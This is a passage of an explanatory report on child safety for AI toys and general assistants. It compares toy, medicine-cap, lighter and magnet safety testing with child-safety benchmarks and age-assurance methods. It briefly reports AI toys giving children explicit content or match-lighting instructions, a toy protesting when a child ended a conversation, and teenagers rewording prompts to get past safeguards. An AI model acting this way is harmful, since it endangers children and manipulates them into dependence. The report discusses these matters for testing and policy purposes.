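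Part of the problem is that the toy company and the model's developer are usually different businesses. PIRG reported in March 2026 that it had found more than 20 toys using ChatGPT. *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, by da Costa, says PIRG's researchers also built teddy bear chatbots in about 15 minutes, and that major AI companies asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that its policies require businesses using its models to keep minors safe. That leaves much of the work to toy companies, which may know very little about language models.

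### Withdrawals, bans and the European regulation

Retailers acted before most governments did. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that by early December Amazon had gone further, removing products from eight brands, including Curio and Alilo, and that brands now need its approval before selling AI toys. AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale.

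Amazon also removed products from Miko, even though PIRG had noted improvements. Miko 3 was less likely than before to protest when a researcher ended a conversation, and a parent could now turn its chatbot off completely. Amazon has not published its approval process, so it is unclear what requirements a toy like this would have to meet to be sold there again.

Two states have passed temporary bans on AI chatbot toys. California's law covers physical products that contain a companion chatbot and are made or marketed for play by children under 16. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), expires on 1 January 2031. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will not sell the toys in California once the ban starts. New York's ban covers toys for children 12 and under and lasts five years from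 22 February 2027. Breaking it can cost up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026).

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argued that a ban was too broad and would deny children potentially beneficial technology. Kumma's improvement gives that objection some force, since a ban treats toys the same whether or not their filters have been fixed, while a test would distinguish them. But there is no agreed test yet, and Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the California bill, described its moratorium as a pause to get the protections right. A short ban makes more sense as a period for developing a test than as a substitute for one.

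Under California's definition, a companion chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions, so the ban might not cover a toy that forgets each conversation. That could encourage manufacturers to limit memory, and limited memory seems to have helped keep Miko's conversations from drifting in 2025. The ban also does not cover a general assistant on a family tablet.

The European Union's Toy Safety Regulation (2025/2509) replaces a 2009 directive and applies from 1 August 2030. Like the directive, it requires toys to be safe when children use them as intended or in a foreseeable way, bearing in mind how children behave. Manufacturers must assess a toy's hazards before selling it, including, for digital toys, risks to children's mental health where relevant. A talking teddy bear with securely attached eyes could therefore still be unsafe if it pressured a lonely six-year-old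 to keep talking.

The regulation covers toys for children under 14 but not a general assistant on a phone. It also has no mental-health equivalent of the small-parts cylinder, so someone will have to decide what to measure, over how many conversations, and how much distress is too much when a child says goodbye. Because there is still little evidence on attachment, manufacturers may find mental-health risks harder to assess than a toy's flammability.

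### Researchers who pose as children

For general assistants, the closest thing to a toy laboratory's test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Several benchmarks simulate child users. Khoo, Chua and Shong built *MinorBench* (2025) after studying how pupils used and misused a chatbot at a middle school. It has 299 questions in six categories, including self-harm and substance use, and scores whether a model refuses them. The six models they tested scored very differently, and each model's score also depended on the instructions it had received beforehand.

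Other early benchmarks divide children by age, as the toy tests do. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) contains 200 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, for two groups: ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *SproutBench* (2025) has 1,283 prompts for ages 0 to 6, 7 to 12 and 13 to 18, and covers emotional dependence and the imitation of dangerous acts as well as forbidden topics. Across 47 models, more interactive answers tended to be less appropriate for the child's age. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that a provider may have to make an assistant less interactive to make it safer for young children.

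Most of these tests score a single answer to a single question. This is like using a new teddy bear for every pull test, and it misses the weakness that PIRG found in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested single questions and longer conversations. Their benchmark, KID-Bench, covers ages 7 to 11 and ten categories of question. In the longer tests, one language model plays the child and reacts to each answer, and another scores the replies from 1 to 5 using criteria from developmental psychology. The largest drop in quality during these conversations was 0.959 points, almost a quarter of the scale. A drop that large was not typical, but it supports the same conclusion as the toy tests.

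Arif and colleagues also measured how much models' scores improved when questions indicated that the user was a child. They compared questions with no sign of the user's age, questions with hints that the user was a child, and questions with the user's age stated explicitly. Hints improved scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age improved them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. For example, a hypothetical model that scored 2.5 without hints would score between 2.7 and 3.7 with them.

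The models can evidently answer children better than they do by default. This supports finding out the user's age, but it doesn't show that every low score was a bad answer. The benchmark measures suitability for children, so an answer that suited a nurse would get a lower score. If nothing suggests a child is asking, a detailed adult explanation may be right for most people who send that question.

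*CAREBench* (2026) tests whether a model notices less obvious risks, such as a child's growing attachment to a chatbot. Some of its questions come from an adult who is trying to win a minor's trust in order to exploit them. A response passes if it recognises the risk and suitably refuses, calms the situation or redirects the user. The score is the share of responses judged unacceptable, and every leading model tested had consequential gaps. Including the adult is useful because an assistant's advice, unlike a toy bear's eye, can help a stranger harm a child.

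Tests of AI assistants also need to account for language and culture, unlike tests of a toy bear, because toddlers chew in much the same way in different countries. Arif and colleagues found that safety was uneven across languages and countries, so a provider can't assume that a pass in English holds elsewhere. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) introduces a benchmark designed for Chinese teenagers and their culture.

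In all these benchmarks, an adult researcher or a language model guesses what a child would type, and may make the child too articulate or too eager to reach the forbidden subject. The toy tests imitate children too, but measuring the strength of a toddler's bite is much easier than writing what a frightened 12-year-old would say. Recordings of real conversations would improve the benchmarks but would reduce the children's privacy.

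### Where the comparison breaks down

If one bear's eye comes off under a 15-pound pull, the eyes of other bears of the same design will probably come off too. But an assistant can answer a question safely one day and badly the next, because language models generate text partly at random. Murray and colleagues found that the toys gave different answers to the same question, and they describe their results as only a sample.

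Testers therefore need many more trials. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1% of the time. Ten trials, the number of times a baby's toy is dropped in testing, have only about a 10% chance of catching it, while about 300 trials have a 95% chance. If a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and if a million children then asked that question, up to 100 could still get the dangerous answer.

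Testing an AI assistant this way costs less than it sounds, because a tester can run 30,000 conversations without buying a new product for each one. But a technician can pull on both eyes and every seam of a teddy bear, while nobody can list everything a child might say to an assistant, so the results cover only the questions asked.

Publishing the test also works less well for AI models than for toys. Designing a bear to survive a 15-pound pull makes it stronger, but training a model on a benchmark's questions may teach it to handle only those questions. A child who words them differently may still get the answer the model gave before that training. Testers can keep some questions secret, but that makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

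A manufacturer can usually pass a toy safety test without making the toy worse, for example by sewing a bear's eyes on firmly. But an assistant can get a perfect score on a test of refusals by refusing everything. A fair test would therefore also include ordinary questions that deserve an answer, such as a 13-year-old's question about periods, and count refusing them as a failure.

The product can also change after the test. An ordinary teddy bear changes only through wear, but FoloToy's customers could switch Kumma to a different language model through a web page. The bear gave its detailed instructions for lighting a match while using one of these other models. A certificate for such a bear would mean little unless it named the model. An assistant's provider can likewise replace the model after a test, which may introduce a new fault.

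An American company that makes a children's product must have it tested again after a material change, such as a new glue for a toy's eyes, and must also test continuing production periodically. A new model, or a change in how an assistant remembers conversations, would surely be a material change too. California has moved some way in this direction. According to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), a California law signed in September requires chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and to submit their products to independent audits. But a provider may replace its model several times in a year, so an annual assessment could describe an assistant that children no longer use.

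## Making adult products hard for children to use

A general AI assistant is more like a bottle of heart pills than a teddy bear. Adults need its full capabilities, but some of what makes it useful to them can hurt a child. No manufacturer can make heart pills safe for a toddler to swallow, so American law requires a cap that is hard for young children to open. It treats cigarette lighters similarly.

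### The test for a child-resistant package

Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) now enforces it. CPSC's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) explains how a laboratory decides whether a package qualifies as child-resistant.

A tester seats two children, aged 42 to 51 months, side by side in a place they know, such as their nursery school. The tester hands each child an identical package and says, "Please try to open this for me." The children have five minutes to try, and they can bang the packages on the floor, talk about them and watch each other. The tester then opens another package in front of them, at normal speed and without explaining how. The tester tells any child who hasn't yet used their teeth that they may, and both children get five more minutes. Before they leave, the tester tells them never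 to open packages like this on their own.

At least 85% of the children tested must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, before they are shown how, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten, according to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*. The laboratory starts with 50 children. The package passes if no more than three open it before the demonstration and no more than five open it in total. It fails if 11 or more open it before the demonstration or 15 or more in total. If the result falls in between, the laboratory tests another 50 children at a time, up to 200. With 200 children, the package passes if no more than 30 open it before the demonstration and no more than 40 in total. The pass mark for the first 50 is stricter than 85% because a bad package could pass a small test by luck.

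The same package then goes to 100 adults aged 50 to 70, half of them 60 or older. Each adult gets only the instructions a customer would get, and has five minutes to open and close the package. They then have one minute to do the same with an identical one. At least 90% must succeed at both.

This panel used to consist of adults aged 18 to 45. According to the Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal, the original test dated from before child-resistant packaging was common, so there was little evidence of how people would cope with it. Packaging World's *Elder-Friendly Rules May Eliminate Some Child-Resistant Packages* reports that adults had complained about hard-to-open packages ever since the act became law. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced the younger adults with older ones.

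The change probably helps children too. A grandfather with arthritis who struggles with a cap may leave it off, and then nothing keeps his visiting grandchildren out of the bottle. Milton Tenenbein, president of the Canadian Association of Poison Control Centres, also argued in *Childproof caps open Pandora's box* that the better answer to older people's difficulties was a child-resistant cap they could open more easily.

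The adult test leaves out some of the people who struggle most. The laboratory excludes anyone with an illness or disability that would interfere with the task. It also excludes adults who fail in the first five minutes and then can't open and close two ordinary bottles. A package that passes with a 90% success rate may therefore be too hard for more than 10% of the older people who buy it.

### The lighter standard

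The fires behind the lighter lawsuits led CPSC to adopt a similar standard for disposable lighters, and it took effect in July 1994. The test uses children of the same age as the packaging test and gives them lighters that have no fuel but signal when a child operates them successfully. According to CPSC, if 11 to 18 of the first 100 children succeed, the laboratory tests another 100, and the lighter fails if 31 or more of the 200 succeed.

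| | Medicine package | Disposable lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 50 to 200, aged 42–51 months | 100 or 200, aged 42–51 months |
| Time allowed | Five minutes, a demonstration, then five more | Five minutes, a demonstration, then five more |
| Children who must fail | 85% in the first five minutes, 80% in ten | 85% |
| Adults tested | 100, aged 50–70 | None |
| Adults who must succeed | 90% | No set share |

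The lighter standard's only requirement concerning adult use is that the child-resistant mechanism must not impair safe operation in normal use. The mechanism must also last for the expected life of the lighter, be hard to override, and reset itself after each use, according to CustomsMobile's *Requirements for cigarette lighters*. Because it resets itself, nobody can forget to re-engage it, as people can forget to put a bottle cap back on.

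CPSC (2012) considered the drawbacks for adults. It expected production costs to rise by 10% to 40%, with an average below 20%, and recognised that some adults would find the new lighters harder to use and might switch to matches. Children can light matches, so each adult who switched would reduce the safety benefit.

### Whether the barriers worked

Far fewer young children now die from swallowing medicines and household chemicals in the roughly 30 categories covered by the packaging rules. CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018* counts 216 deaths of children under five in 1972 and an average of about 24 a year from 2016 to 2018, a fall of almost 90%. Child-resistant caps don't explain the whole decline, because medical care and the medicines themselves also changed over those decades.

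In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (1996), CPSC economist Gregory Rodgers tried to isolate the effect of the packaging on yearly death rates from 1964 to 1992, allowing for the long-term improvement in child safety and for changes in how much prescription medicine people took. He estimated that the packaging had cut the death rate from these drugs among children under five by up to 45%, or about 460 fewer deaths between 1974 and 1992.

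Many young children still get hold of medicines. Over eight months in 2017, researchers surveyed people who had called five American poison centres because a child of five or younger had got into pills while unsupervised. The drug-safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills reports that 4,496 callers took part, 62% of those eligible, so the centres must have received more than 7,000 such calls.

*Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard for child resistant cigarette lighters* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) compared fires started by children under five with fires started by older children. Fewer smokers and more smoke alarms should have reduced both kinds of fire, but the standard was aimed only at the younger group. In cases supplied by local fire departments, children under five started 80 of 113 fires (71%) in 1985–87 and 144 of 298 (48%) in 1997–99.

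After adjusting for population changes, Smith and colleagues estimated that the standard had reduced fires started by children under five by 58% (95% confidence interval: 38% to 77%). Applied nationally, this reduction implies that the standard prevented about 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998. Investigators also recovered 59 child-resistant lighters from fires started by young children, and someone had disabled the mechanism on 13 of them.

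Smith and colleagues worked for CPSC and were evaluating its own rule, but later research supports their findings. *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations* (Viscusi and Dalafave, 2022) used emergency-room data from 1990 to 2019, with adults as the comparison group. It estimated that the standard reduced lighter injuries among children under five by 71%. Injuries among those aged 5 to 17 also fell by 38% relative to adults. If the standard protected older children too, Smith and colleagues' comparison understates its effect on younger ones.

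### The lulling effect

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist and one of the authors of that favourable study of lighters, is also the best-known critic of safety caps. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he found no significant change in the rate of aspirin poisonings after caps became compulsory for aspirin in 1972. Over the same period, poisonings from painkillers rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Higher sales explained part of the rise. But Viscusi attributed 47% of it to an unexplained shift that began in 1972, which he put at 3,500 extra poisonings a year. (A blog post that reprints his conclusion, Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, mistakenly calls these deaths.)

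Viscusi argued that the caps had given parents a false sense of security. Parents who believed a bottle was childproof took less care over where they kept it, and some left awkward caps off. They also grew careless with products that had no safety cap. Injury researchers call this risk compensation, in which people "use up" extra safety, as Hedlund puts it, by taking more risks.

One reply is that Viscusi counted poisonings, which can include a child who swallowed a single tablet, while Rodgers counted deaths. If a cap slows a child enough for a parent to arrive after two tablets instead of 20, it prevents a death without preventing a poisoning. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a lot else changed in the 1970s. Viscusi looked at CPSC's work more broadly in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* and found no clear evidence that it had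 made products safer.

The best evidence that parents relax when a product is child-resistant comes from lighters. Viscusi and Dalafave describe a 1990 field study of 200 households with young children, commissioned by the lighter manufacturer BIC. After the families received child-resistant lighters, parents' perception of the danger fell by 38%. This need not matter much, because only 5% of the children could work the new lighters, compared with 38% for ordinary ones.

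The risk depends on how often a child gets hold of a lighter and on the chance that the child can then light it. The new design divided that chance by 7.6, so parents would have had to leave lighters within reach 7.6 times as often to cancel the benefit. Careless parents can more easily cancel the benefit of a child-resistant bottle cap, because leaving it off removes the barrier completely. If a cap stops 80% of children when it is on, but the family leaves it off half the time, it stops only 40% overall.

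Parents could relax in the same way about an assistant. A mother who turns on parental controls may stop asking her son what he talks to it about, just as another parent may stop putting the pills on a high shelf. He is probably still safer if the controls catch most dangerous conversations, but he may be worse off than before if they catch few. Providers could limit the problem by telling parents how often the controls fail and by not describing an assistant as "safe for kids", just as even a good bottle cap is officially called only "child-resistant".

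### High-powered magnets

Small magnets show what can happen when a product appeals to children and its sellers rely on an age label. A typical set contains 216 shiny balls, each 5 mm across, and costs less than $20. Adults build sculptures with the balls or fiddle with them at their desks, and sellers market many sets for people aged 14 and over. Sellers also offer small magnets as fake piercings, which some 14-year-olds may well want.

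Two swallowed magnets can attract each other through the walls of a child's intestine, trapping the tissue between them until it dies. The symptoms resemble those of a stomach bug, so doctors may miss the cause. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) describes a study of 596 patients aged up to 21 who were treated at 25 children's hospitals between 2017 and 2019, nearly all for swallowing magnets. About 46% needed a procedure to remove the magnets or deal with complications, and nearly one in ten had an injury such as a perforated bowel. CPSC knows of seven deaths from swallowing such magnets, two of them outside the United States.

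In October 2014 CPSC issued a rule requiring magnets in magnet sets to be weak if they were small enough to fit in the cylinder used to test toys for small parts. The rule took effect in April 2015, but a federal appeals court overturned it in November 2016. The court found that CPSC had not adequately supported its conclusions about how many injuries the sets caused and how much the public needed them, but it did not decide that the magnets were safe. The sets then returned to the market, mostly through online sellers.

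| Years | Position of the rule | Estimated emergency-room cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | Not yet issued | 2,300 |
| 2014–2016 | Issued, in force from April 2015 | 1,300 |
| 2017–2021 | Overturned | 2,400 |

Cases fell by more than 40% and then rose again after the court's decision. That pattern is better evidence than a fall alone, because any other explanation has to account for both changes. But the low period includes more than a year before the rule took effect, and hospital records didn't identify the product in about 75% of cases. CPSC argued that most of those cases probably involved magnets sold for amusement or jewellery, because these made up most of the cases where the product was known.

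In 2022 CPSC issued a broader rule that also covers magnetic jewellery and other desk toys. Each loose magnet that fits in the cylinder must have a *flux index*, a measure of magnetic strength, below 50. The usual 5 mm balls measure 300 to 400, six to eight times the limit. Magnets sold only to professionals, researchers or school educators for their work are exempt.

An age label could do little to prevent these injuries, because once the balls are out of the box, whoever finds one under the sofa won't see the warning. A parent who reads "Ages 14 and over" also won't learn from it that two swallowed magnets can perforate a bowel, and could just as easily conclude that the puzzles are difficult. A clearer warning might have prevented some injuries, but only if someone read it and then kept track of 216 tiny balls.

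### Why design ranks above warnings

Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a danger through design, for example by using a weaker magnet that is safe even if the whole family forgets about it. If they can't, they put a barrier, such as a bottle cap, between the danger and the user. They rely on warnings such as "keep out of reach of children" only for whatever danger remains. They prefer this order because each measure depends more on people's behavior than the one before it. A warning works only if someone sees it, understands it and follows it every time.

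Parents are still necessary under this ranking. When the lighter standard took effect, CPSC chairman Ann Brown called the child-resistant mechanism "only a second line of defense", and Smith and colleagues recommended continued campaigns to tell parents that some children can still work the lighters. Warnings are also cheap, and there may be no better safeguard for a kitchen knife.

Training an assistant not to explain how to hide an eating disorder is a design measure. An age check is a barrier, and a line under the text box saying that users must be 13 is a warning. If a provider could change the design without taking much away from adults, making the warning more prominent is not a substitute. But removing a danger may also remove something that adults value. Adults who lost their magnetic desk toys could fidget with something else, but a nurse who can't ask about overdoses has lost something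 more important.

### Applying the two-sided test to assistants

No American law applies either of these tests to an assistant, but a provider could use the packaging test almost unchanged. One group of testers would try to get answers that could harm a minor. A second group, made up of adults, would bring legitimate tasks, such as a nurse checking a dangerous dose or a novelist writing about an overdose, and the provider would record how many got a useful answer within a minute. The second group's results would expose an assistant that protected minors by refusing everything.

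The adult group should include people who find technology difficult, since the packaging test shows that a panel can easily leave them out. The pass mark might also have to be higher than 90%. If an assistant has 100 million adult users, a 90% standard could leave ten million of them unable to get something they need. Some would switch to an assistant with fewer safeguards, as some people may have switched from lighters to matches.

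The record of caps and lighters shows that a safeguard can be worthwhile even if some children get round it. Packaging can pass the child test even if up to 20% of the children open it, yet child-resistant packaging has probably saved hundreds of lives. But that 20% comes from a single ten-minute session. Suppose a teenager has a 20% chance of getting past an assistant's safeguard each time he rewords a question, and that the attempts are independent. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Testers should therefore let people keep trying. They should also let them look up other people's tricks, because a 15-year-old who finds a wording that works can post it online for thousands of others.

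Even so, a barrier that teenagers can defeat may stop some of them. Most older children can work a child-resistant lighter, according to Smith and colleagues, but Viscusi and Dalafave found fewer injuries among those aged 5 to 17. Some of these children may have avoided fires that a younger sibling would have started. Others may have been playing idly with a lighter and given up when it didn't light at once. A small obstacle might likewise put off a bored 13-year-old who is curious about what an assistant will say, but it is much less likely to stop one who is desperate.

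A child-resistant cap can stop young children but not adults because a three-year-old has weak hands and can't follow the instruction to push down while turning. A similar barrier could work for the youngest users of an assistant. For example, an app might require the answer to seven times eight before it opens its settings, which would stop most five-year-olds and very few parents, though many children know the answer by the age of ten.

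A barrier can't rely on a similar difference in ability between a 15-year-old and an adult. The 15-year-old has strong hands, reads well, and is probably better with a phone than many people in their sixties. A technical obstacle hard enough to stop him would also stop many of them, so it would fail the adult side of the test. A provider has to tell him apart from an adult by something other than skill, such as the date of birth on an official document.

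## Ways of establishing a user's age, and how often they err

*Age assurance* is the general term for any method of finding out or estimating a user's age. Providers have five main methods.

| Method | What it needs | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A question at sign-up | A birth date that nobody has checked |
| Age signal | An age that someone enters when setting up a device | One of four age brackets |
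| Age verification | An official document or trusted record, often with a selfie | A date of birth, or confirmation that the user is over some age |
| Age estimation | Usually a live photo of the user's face | An estimated age, or a yes or no |
| Age inference | An account's history or conversations | A guess, often with a probability, that the user is a minor |

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that European Commission guidelines set five criteria for these methods: accuracy, reliability in everyday conditions, resistance to evasion, intrusiveness and discrimination. A method can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a passport gives an exact date of birth but can't show who is using the phone an hour later.

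### Asking the user, or the parent

A child can get past self-declaration by entering an earlier year of birth. British guidance on pornography sites rules out the method, as do the rules that California's attorney general proposed in May 2026, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

Self-declaration is still useful to a provider, because people have little reason to pretend to be younger. A girl who says she is 12 is probably telling the truth, but a claim to be 30 is much weaker evidence. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), people who say at sign-up that they are under 18 get the teenage safeguards automatically, while a stated adult age is only one clue among several.

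California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, moves the question from the app to the device. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) gives the text as the legislature amended it in September. Suppose a mother sets up a phone for her 14-year-old son. The process would run as follows:

1. The operating system asks her for the birth date or age of the phone's primary user.
2. Her son downloads an assistant and opens it, and the app must request his age signal from the operating system or the app store.
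3. The app receives a bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. It doesn't receive his birth date.
4. The law then treats the provider as knowing that he is 13 to 15, even if it deliberately ignores the signal.

COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, gives companies a reason not to ask users their age, and Step 4 removes that reason. California will fine a company up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one, though a company that makes a good-faith effort is not liable if the age signal is wrong.

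Nobody has to check what the mother enters. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* notes that the age bracket depends solely on the account holder's answer. The signal is therefore a form of self-declaration, but probably more reliable than the usual kind, because a parent often provides it, before the child wants to get into any particular app. It fails if the boy sets up the phone himself and says he is 25.

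The signal also describes only the phone's primary user, and the act imposes no liability if someone else is typing, such as a nine-year-old who has borrowed her father's phone. If a provider has "clear and convincing" information of its own, it must go by that instead of the signal. The act's examples involve a parent who has told the company a child's age. The act doesn't say whether a child's remark in a conversation or a classifier's estimate would count.

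A web browser may be the easiest way to avoid the signal. The legislature dropped a plan to extend the system to browsers and websites, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group that had opposed the plan over privacy and free speech. A teenager who has never used an assistant's app and opens its website on a laptop sends no signal. Eichen and Leong expect companion chatbots to need another method on the web. The proposed rules would allow facial analysis, government identification, or a cryptographic proof that confirms whether someone is a minor and reveals nothing else.

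### Checking a document

ChatGPT uses a company called Persona to check ages. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or similar document and takes a live selfie. Persona reads the date of birth, compares the selfie with the photo on the document, and sends OpenAI the date of birth but not the document. Other services rely on records that someone else has already checked, such as a credit card account, a mobile phone contract or a digital identity wallet. British guidance accepts all three for pornography sites.

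An identity document is better than any other method for checking whether a user has turned 18, because it is accurate to the day. Documents are less useful for lower age limits, because few 13-year-olds have a driving licence, and requiring them shuts out adults who have no suitable papers.

Most of the remaining errors occur when the user is not the person named on the document. Comparing the selfie with the photo stops a boy from using his father's licence, but it doesn't stop his father from doing the check for him or his older sister from lending him her verified account. Lueks and colleagues explain that, for material such as hardcore pornography, German law requires sites to first identify the user reliably and then authenticate the same user at every visit. This makes lending an account harder, but it would be a nuisance for someone who opens an assistant ten times a day to ask about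 recipes and spreadsheets.

### Estimating age from a face

*Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) describes facial age estimation in four steps. The user takes a live photo, a trained model analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure, the service receives a result, and the system deletes the photo. The user doesn't need to show a document or be identified.

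The main independent test comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency. For the first round, reported in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran six companies' algorithms on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. For people aged 18 to 24, one algorithm's mean absolute error (the average gap between estimated and true age, in either direction) was 2.7 years with arrest photos, and another's was 5.1 years with webcam photos from the border.

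An average error of three years matters a great deal when a user is close to 18. The table shows what would happen if errors averaged three years and followed a bell curve centred on the true age, so its percentages are calculated rather than taken from a test.

| True age | Passes as an adult if the cut-off is 18 | Passes as an adult if the cut-off is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 40% | 1.7% |
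| 20 | 70% | 9% |
| 30 | over 99% | 91% |

With a cut-off of 18, four in ten 17-year-olds pass. Raising the cut-off to 25 stops nearly all of them, but sends 91% of 20-year-olds to a second check, such as showing identification. British shops similarly ask anyone buying alcohol who looks under 25 to prove their age. The gap between the legal age and the cut-off is called a buffer.

In practice, age estimates may not be centred on the true age. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) found that its model overestimated younger people's ages and underestimated older people's, with the crossover somewhere between 30 and 40. On one set of photos, the average error across all ages was almost zero because the two tendencies cancelled out. If a model overestimated 17-year-olds' ages by one year on average, half of them would pass a cut-off of 18.

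NIST tests the 25-year cut-off by measuring the share of minors an algorithm judges to be over 25. NIST calls this error a false positive, but for a provider looking for minors it is a false negative. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in the update of 15 May 2026, an algorithm from the company Dermalog had the lowest rate, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. In the first round, two years earlier, rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. A provider that buys the software therefore needs to know which algorithm it is getting and how old that algorithm is.

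Accuracy also depends on sex. In one of NIST's tests, an algorithm from Entrust wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men to be too young. These rates were the lowest NIST had recorded for women and the second lowest for men.

Differences by skin tone are harder to measure because NIST (2026) compares people by region of birth, as a stand-in for ethnicity. In February 2026, the smallest average error for South Asian women was 2.5 years (Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). A month earlier, one result for white men aged 18 to 30 was 1.71 years (Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*). The two figures may not cover the same ages or kinds of photo, so they are only weak evidence of a gap. Hanaoka and colleagues found that sex, region of birth, age and image quality all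 affected accuracy, and that no algorithm was best for everyone.

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial similarly found that some systems were less accurate near the age limits for non-Caucasian users and for those who appeared female. It also found that Indigenous Australians were underrepresented in the photos that companies used for training. Systems are more likely to misjudge the ages of people in these groups, so a 19-year-old may have to show a passport or a 17-year-old may pass as an adult.

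The Australian trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 companies, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Thirteen of the companies offered age estimation, and the best systems were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. Most also correctly recognised at least 92% of adults when the cut-off was an estimated age of 19. That rate doesn't measure how many 17-year-olds the systems also put at 19 or over.

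The government described age assurance as practical and achievable. *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, stressed the "significant gaps and margins of error". Both views can be true, because a system can easily tell 12-year-olds from 30-year-olds and still do badly at telling 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. The trial's report calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect facial estimation to enforce an exact age without accepting some errors or adding a buffer.

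A minor can try to fool the check with a photo of an adult, a deepfake, or software that replaces the camera's picture with a recording. Companies sell defences against all of these, but NIST's evaluation doesn't cover them, and Hanaoka and colleagues didn't measure the effect of make-up or disguises. A minor can also defeat the check by having an older friend look into the camera for five seconds.

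Estimates are more accurate if the software also has an earlier photo of the same person at a known age. In results NIST presented in 2025, this cut one algorithm's average error from 3.02 to 1.99 years. But it requires someone to keep the earlier photo, and one of the method's main attractions is that no photo has to be kept.

### Inferring age from behaviour and text

An assistant has an unusual amount of a user's writing from which to estimate age. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a study of teenagers' posts about companion chatbots, used a language model to pick out posts whose writers were probably 13 to 17. The model could select a post if the writer stated an age, if there was one very strong clue and one moderate one, or if at least three moderate clues, such as homework, prom and bullying, clearly fitted teenage life. Slang and a dramatic tone were not enough.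 The study treated the results as a rough sorting, not as verified ages.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test so far in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*. Their system has to quote the words it bases its decision on and check that those words describe the person typing. For example, "My daughter has an exam on Friday" mentions school but suggests that the speaker is an adult. They tested the system on 1,665 conversations in Chinese, none of which stated the speaker's age or school year. It found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it labelled as minors were minors.

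People find the task difficult too. Fifty adults read 40 of the conversations, many chosen for difficulty, and got 73% right on average, but 55% on the borderline ones.

These results probably overstate how accurate the system would be with real users. A language model wrote the conversations, and real teenagers may give fewer clues to their age. Half of the speakers were minors, a much larger share than most assistants are likely to have. The system also classified speakers as adults when the evidence was insufficient. That rule is convenient for a benchmark, but a provider that adopted it would give the adult version to every child who gave too few clues, such as mentions of school.

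A smaller study shows how badly a language model can judge age from style. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) collected three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" from writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about wanting hockey season tickets. Lee asked six leading models to match the answers to the writers.

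Claude Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old's answer to the correct age in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42. Three models did no better overall than guessing, although their stated confidence averaged 73% to 88%. When Lee removed the list of ages and asked the models to estimate the age themselves, even the best model came close to the 17-year-old's true age only a third of the time.

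Lee chose answers that run against the stereotype, and three texts can't show how often models make this mistake. But teenagers do write formally when they ask for help with an essay, so some would pass as adults without trying. A teenager who wants to pass as an adult can mention a job and a mortgage. Models could also mistake adults for minors, since parents and teachers write about school too.

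### ChatGPT's age prediction

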